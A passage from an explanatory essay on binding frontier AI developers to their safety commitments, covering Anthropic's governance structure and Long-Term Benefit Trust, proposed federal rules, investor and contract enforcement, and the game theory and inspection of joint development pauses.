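4. *A speed limit on self-improvement.* A developer would wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model in research to build its successors.
5. *Pacing the frontier.* Government and industry would together govern how fast the most advanced models develop.

The waiting period is the most novel of these. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, so the legal rule would be four to six times as long. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 69 days apart. At that pace, a 90-day wait would prevent a model from helping with such research until after its successor had come out. Companies would be tempted to call a model a minor update to avoid the wait. The rule also governs what happens inside a company before any release, where outsiders see least, so it would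 depend heavily on the embedded evaluators.

Amodei argues that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees on both points. He would let Congress override state rules on frontier AI only in the narrow areas that a federal law already covers. But he says Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that careful companies can make the risks very small.

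On October 16, Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and that the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

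Anthropic's own proposals from June strengthen the criticism. At that time, Amodei wanted the government to authorise and inspect any private evaluators and to be able to block models that posed "unacceptable risks", a much lower bar than imminent catastrophe. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own framework. Legislators who had read the June proposals would have had good reason to feel misled by the draft, although a defender could say that a draft meant to win Republican votes is only a starting point, and that companies don't owe the public a consistent negotiating position.

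Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough." The November essay is much closer to the June position, though an essay does not bind the company in a negotiation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that any bill will have to pass a Congress that Democrats control from January 2027 and then go to a president who has dismissed calls for regulation.

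## Company charters, contracts and agreements between developers

A developer that wants its safety promises to last can use its charter, a contract or an agreement with its rivals to give someone else the power to enforce them, without waiting for Congress. The value of such an arrangement depends on who can undo it, how much notice they must give, what they would lose by undoing it, and who can enforce it in the meantime.

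Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has weak protections against being loosened later. Anthropic's board can change it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and doesn't have to publish the new text until the day it takes effect. The only penalty the company faces for a change is some damage to its reputation. No outsider can enforce the policy unless a state law covers it.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

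A charter is harder to change than a policy. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other directors | No |
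| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | The public, and the founders themselves | The remaining 49.9% | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Its trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and they choose their own successors. Anthropic designed the trust so that the trustees have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees elected one of five directors at first and a majority only later.

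Anthropic's trustees can't order a pause. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to persuade or replace the directors, and a launch could be over by then. The four current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, although a trustee doesn't need to be an AI researcher to question a plan to break a commitment.

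Vacancies have also weakened the trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) pointed out in early October that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie. The trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board but went about five months without one, though the trustees could have filled the seat at any point.

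### Who can overrule the trust

Before the share sale, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust, Fortune (2026) reported in June. loops found no such power in the charter, which let shareholders convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. The power presumably came from the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published at the time.

The trust's share has no expiry date, but its powers can still be amended. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the power to undo the trust now lies mostly inside the company. That protects it from investors who want faster growth, but the founders include the chief executive and the president, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check. Whether it can do so therefore depends largely on the employees. Some joined because of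 Anthropic's safety promises, but many also own stock, and a long pause could make it worth less.

Anthropic's founders could keep control for decades. Their share lasts until fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow the split among the public's shares. Once the share ends, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*.

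Shareholders who can't win a vote can sometimes sue instead. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed company can sue over that duty if together they own 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on November 20, about 22,500 shares were worth $2 million. Winning is much harder than qualifying to sue, because the law protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. People who own no shares can't sue under this duty. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly" (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026)).

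OpenAI's experience shows that a formal power may be worth little when people resist it. Its nonprofit board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on November 17, 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. In the same situation, Anthropic's investors could not outvote its trust, but its engineers could still threaten to resign.

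OpenAI's later promises to two attorneys general are easier to enforce because a state can go to court, but they may not be permanent either. A critic quoted by Fortune said that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a share sale, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask to modify the agreement.

### Claims by investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, so many more people now have a financial reason to check what the company says about safety. Buyers in a US public offering can sue over a false statement of an important fact in the offering documents without proving intent to deceive. For later statements, they generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

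Companies in other industries have paid large settlements over their safety claims. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, the company assured the public that the model was as safe as any airplane that had ever flown, although an internal review had already found a continuing safety problem with its flight-control software. A second 737 MAX crashed in 2019. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors, without admitting or denying them. Massey Energy told investors that its mines were becoming safer before an explosion at one of them killed 29 miners in 2010. The company that bought Massey later settled the investors' suit for $265 million. Both settlements were far larger than the $1 million penalty cap in California's AI law.

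Investors have less success suing over vague promises. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders, who argued that the chief executive's misconduct had made the company's publicity about its ethics code misleading. The court regarded the code as aspirational. On that reasoning, Larkspur, the invented company with the biology filter, could tell investors that it cares deeply about safety with almost no legal risk, but it would take a risk by telling them that staff read every flagged conversation within a day. Because lawyers know this, a listed company's safety documents may well become vaguer.

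Securities law also protects investors' money, not the public. If a company breaks a safety promise and its share price rises, its investors have no loss to sue over. A company that openly withdraws a promise it made in good faith has usually not defrauded anyone. So the threat of a suit discourages companies from saying one thing and doing another, but it does little to stop them from weakening their promises.

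### Contracts and staff

A contract has an advantage over a framework because neither side can change it alone. A hospital group could buy Larkspur's model on condition that the filter stays at least as strict as at launch, with a refund and the right to end the contract if it doesn't. Larkspur would then need the group's agreement to loosen the filter, but the group could agree in return for a discount and might have no reason to tell anyone.

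A safeguard in a contract is also harder to keep when the other party doesn't want it. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic kept the restrictions because it was prepared to lose the customer, but a developer that depended on that customer might have dropped them.

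Other contracts make safety promises harder to keep. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, fall due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Spread evenly, that is about $8 billion over a six-week delay like the one Anthropic announced in November. During a delay, the company can still use the machines to serve customers or run research, but a year-long pause would leave it paying for a lot of capacity it had ordered for larger models. A developer could reduce this cost by negotiating the right to postpone deliveries during a safety pause. Anthropic's policy requires the officer in charge of it to review major contracts for consistency with the policy, and that review would be a good time to ask for such a right.

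Staff are often the first to know that a practice has slipped. Under its policy, Anthropic lets them report suspected breaches anonymously and to more than one recipient, promises them protection from retaliation, and updates the board every quarter. If a report concerns the officer in charge of the policy, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and it "may" tell the public but does not have to.

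Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns or disclosing that such a clause exists. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing stock they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the terms. A promise written into an employee's contract is safer than one in a policy, because the board can't amend the contract by publishing a new version. State laws such as California's now also protect some reports of safety concerns.

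### Making a framework harder to weaken than to strengthen

Most frameworks can be weakened as easily as they can be strengthened. A developer could treat the two differently with a few rules:

1. A change that raises the level of protection takes effect at once.
2. A change that lowers it takes effect 60 days after publication, and only if an outside body approves.
3. If the developer and the outside body disagree about which kind of change it is, the slower route applies.
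4. The developer can lower protection immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days without approval.
5. Changes to these rules take the slower route too.

Without the fifth rule, a company could delete the other four and weaken its safeguards the next day. Even with it, a board could ignore all five, because they would still be only company policy. The rules would be more binding if they were in the company's charter, or in a contract that lets the outside body sue.

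The rules would have made a difference in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. With 60 days' notice, the change would have taken effect on July 13, so Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard at launch or delay the release by 52 days. Notice alone would probably not have stopped the February 2026 rewrite, which the company had been considering for about a year. Stopping that change would have depended on whether the outside body was willing to refuse it.

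The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an obvious candidate to block changes that weaken Anthropic's safety policy. It already approves outside reviewers of risk reports, but Anthropic only has to consult it on changes to the policy. Giving it a veto over weaker rules would be a small amendment, though the veto could be lost if the trust itself were changed or dissolved.

### Why neither company pauses alone

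None of these devices deals with Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its unilateral pause, which was that its rivals would carry on. The numbers in this table are invented. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to company A and the second is its value to company B.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If developer B pauses, developer A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore continues either way, and so does B. Each ends up with 2, although both would have got 3 by pausing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

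Inspections can remove the incentive to cheat on a joint pause. Suppose A cheats, and B has a chance c of finding out at once and resuming its own work. A gets 4 if B doesn't find out and 2 if B does, so it expects 4 − 2c. That is less than the 3 it would get by keeping to the pause whenever c is above 50%. Inspections that detect cheating only slightly more than half the time could therefore sustain the agreement, as long as the company that finds cheating does resume work.

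A company that fears the technology may not want to cheat. Suppose the danger makes racing ahead alone worth only 2.5 to A. A would then rather pause if B pauses, but it still loses badly by pausing alone. If A thinks B will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 3p and continuing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), so pausing is better only if p is above 80%. If A has five rivals and thinks each has an independent 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all five pause is only 59% (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Companies that all want a joint pause could therefore keep going because none is sure enough that the others will pause.

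Inspectors would first need to know what the companies had agreed to stop. Pretraining a very large model occupies many chips for weeks, so records of chips and electricity would help reveal it. Reinforcement learning, research experiments and ordinary customer traffic can run on the same chips, so outsiders couldn't fully check Anthropic's delay in November. Inspectors would need logs of the jobs run inside the data centres, and could compare them with suppliers' delivery records. Google sells computing capacity to Anthropic and also competes with it, so inspectors would have to be neutral and keep each company's records from the others.

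American competition law is another obstacle to a joint pause, because a pause is an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected its defence that price competition would endanger the public. Courts might treat a narrow safety agreement more leniently, but few company lawyers would want to take that risk. Congress could remove the risk by exempting such agreements.

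### Anthropic's clause on competitors

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains three promises that depend on rivals. Two of them can require a delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the company's AI research threshold.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it lacks one, it must delay until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

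*The competitors are careful.* If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does.

If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match the result, but it doesn't necessarily have to delay.

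The first two promises do not cover the situation Anthropic most fears, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. The policy requires no delay in that case. Anthropic has reportedly met the research threshold, so these promises may already apply. But Anthropic and OpenAI released leading models two days apart in September, so Anthropic probably lacks clear evidence that it is far ahead.

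A rival copying the second promise wouldn't solve the problem, because the promise helps sustain good behaviour but can't start it. If both companies adopt it before either has strong safeguards, neither can find strong evidence that the other is careful, so the promise doesn't require either to delay.

Each company could commit to pause on a certain date if all the others on a list had signed the same commitment by then. No company would risk pausing alone by signing, because the commitment would take effect only if all of them signed. Some American states have a compact on presidential elections with a similar condition: it takes effect only when states with a majority of electoral votes have joined. Developers would still need inspections to confirm that every company had paused.

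Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but would otherwise slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. A month later, Amodei announced several unilateral steps, including the delay to pretraining. A company can evidently manage a short pause alone even if it would refuse a long one.

### The White House accord

Anthropic and other developers pledged to partner with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (2026). The pledge applies to several rivals at once, so no signatory puts itself at a disadvantage by keeping it. It requires much less than a joint pause would, because a company can continue training while it works with an auditor.

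Courts don't ordinarily enforce a political pledge unless a law, a regulation or a contract repeats it. A company that boasted about its auditors while refusing them access might face a claim for deceiving customers or investors, but not for breaking the pledge itself. The White House has more influence, since the government buys AI and has already got Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict models. Officials can choose whether to use that influence, though, and a later administration may care less.

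The accord could still help the signatories check what the others are doing if they all gave their auditors the same access and let them report on the same questions. For a joint pause, they would also need to agree on what would stop, what conditions would start and end the pause, and how to deal with developers outside the accord, in China or elsewhere.

### When the rule is wrong

The case against binding a company tightly is that early rules are often bad. Anthropic says it found specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", and now prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should be able to make. Tight binding can also give a company a reason to drop a promise entirely if adjusting it is too difficult, which would leave the people who relied on it with no commitment.

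This is a good argument for letting developers change their methods, but a weaker one for letting them lower the level of protection whenever they like. Anthropic already makes this distinction in its policy on safeguards against known biological and chemical weapons. The specifics may change, but the company "will maintain equally or more robust measures over time."

One practical test of a rule change is whether the new rule could let through a model that the old one would have stopped. Suppose Larkspur wants to replace its four-week outside attack on the filter with two weeks of human testing and an automated search. If it tries both methods on the same filter and the new one finds at least as many ways past it, Larkspur has only changed its method and should be free to go ahead. If Larkspur instead doubles the share of dangerous requests that may get through, it has lowered the protection,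 even if it has a sensible reason.

Anthropic's July 2026 change to its research threshold would fail this test because it could only make the threshold harder to meet. Under the slower route, Anthropic would have published the change, waited 60 days and asked an outside body for its agreement, which it might well have given.

The test doesn't work when the old and new measures have nothing in common, as when a company replaces a duty to pause with a duty to publish reports. Such changes should take the slower route by default, because that would delay an improvement by only 60 days, while a mistaken cut in protection could last until something goes wrong.
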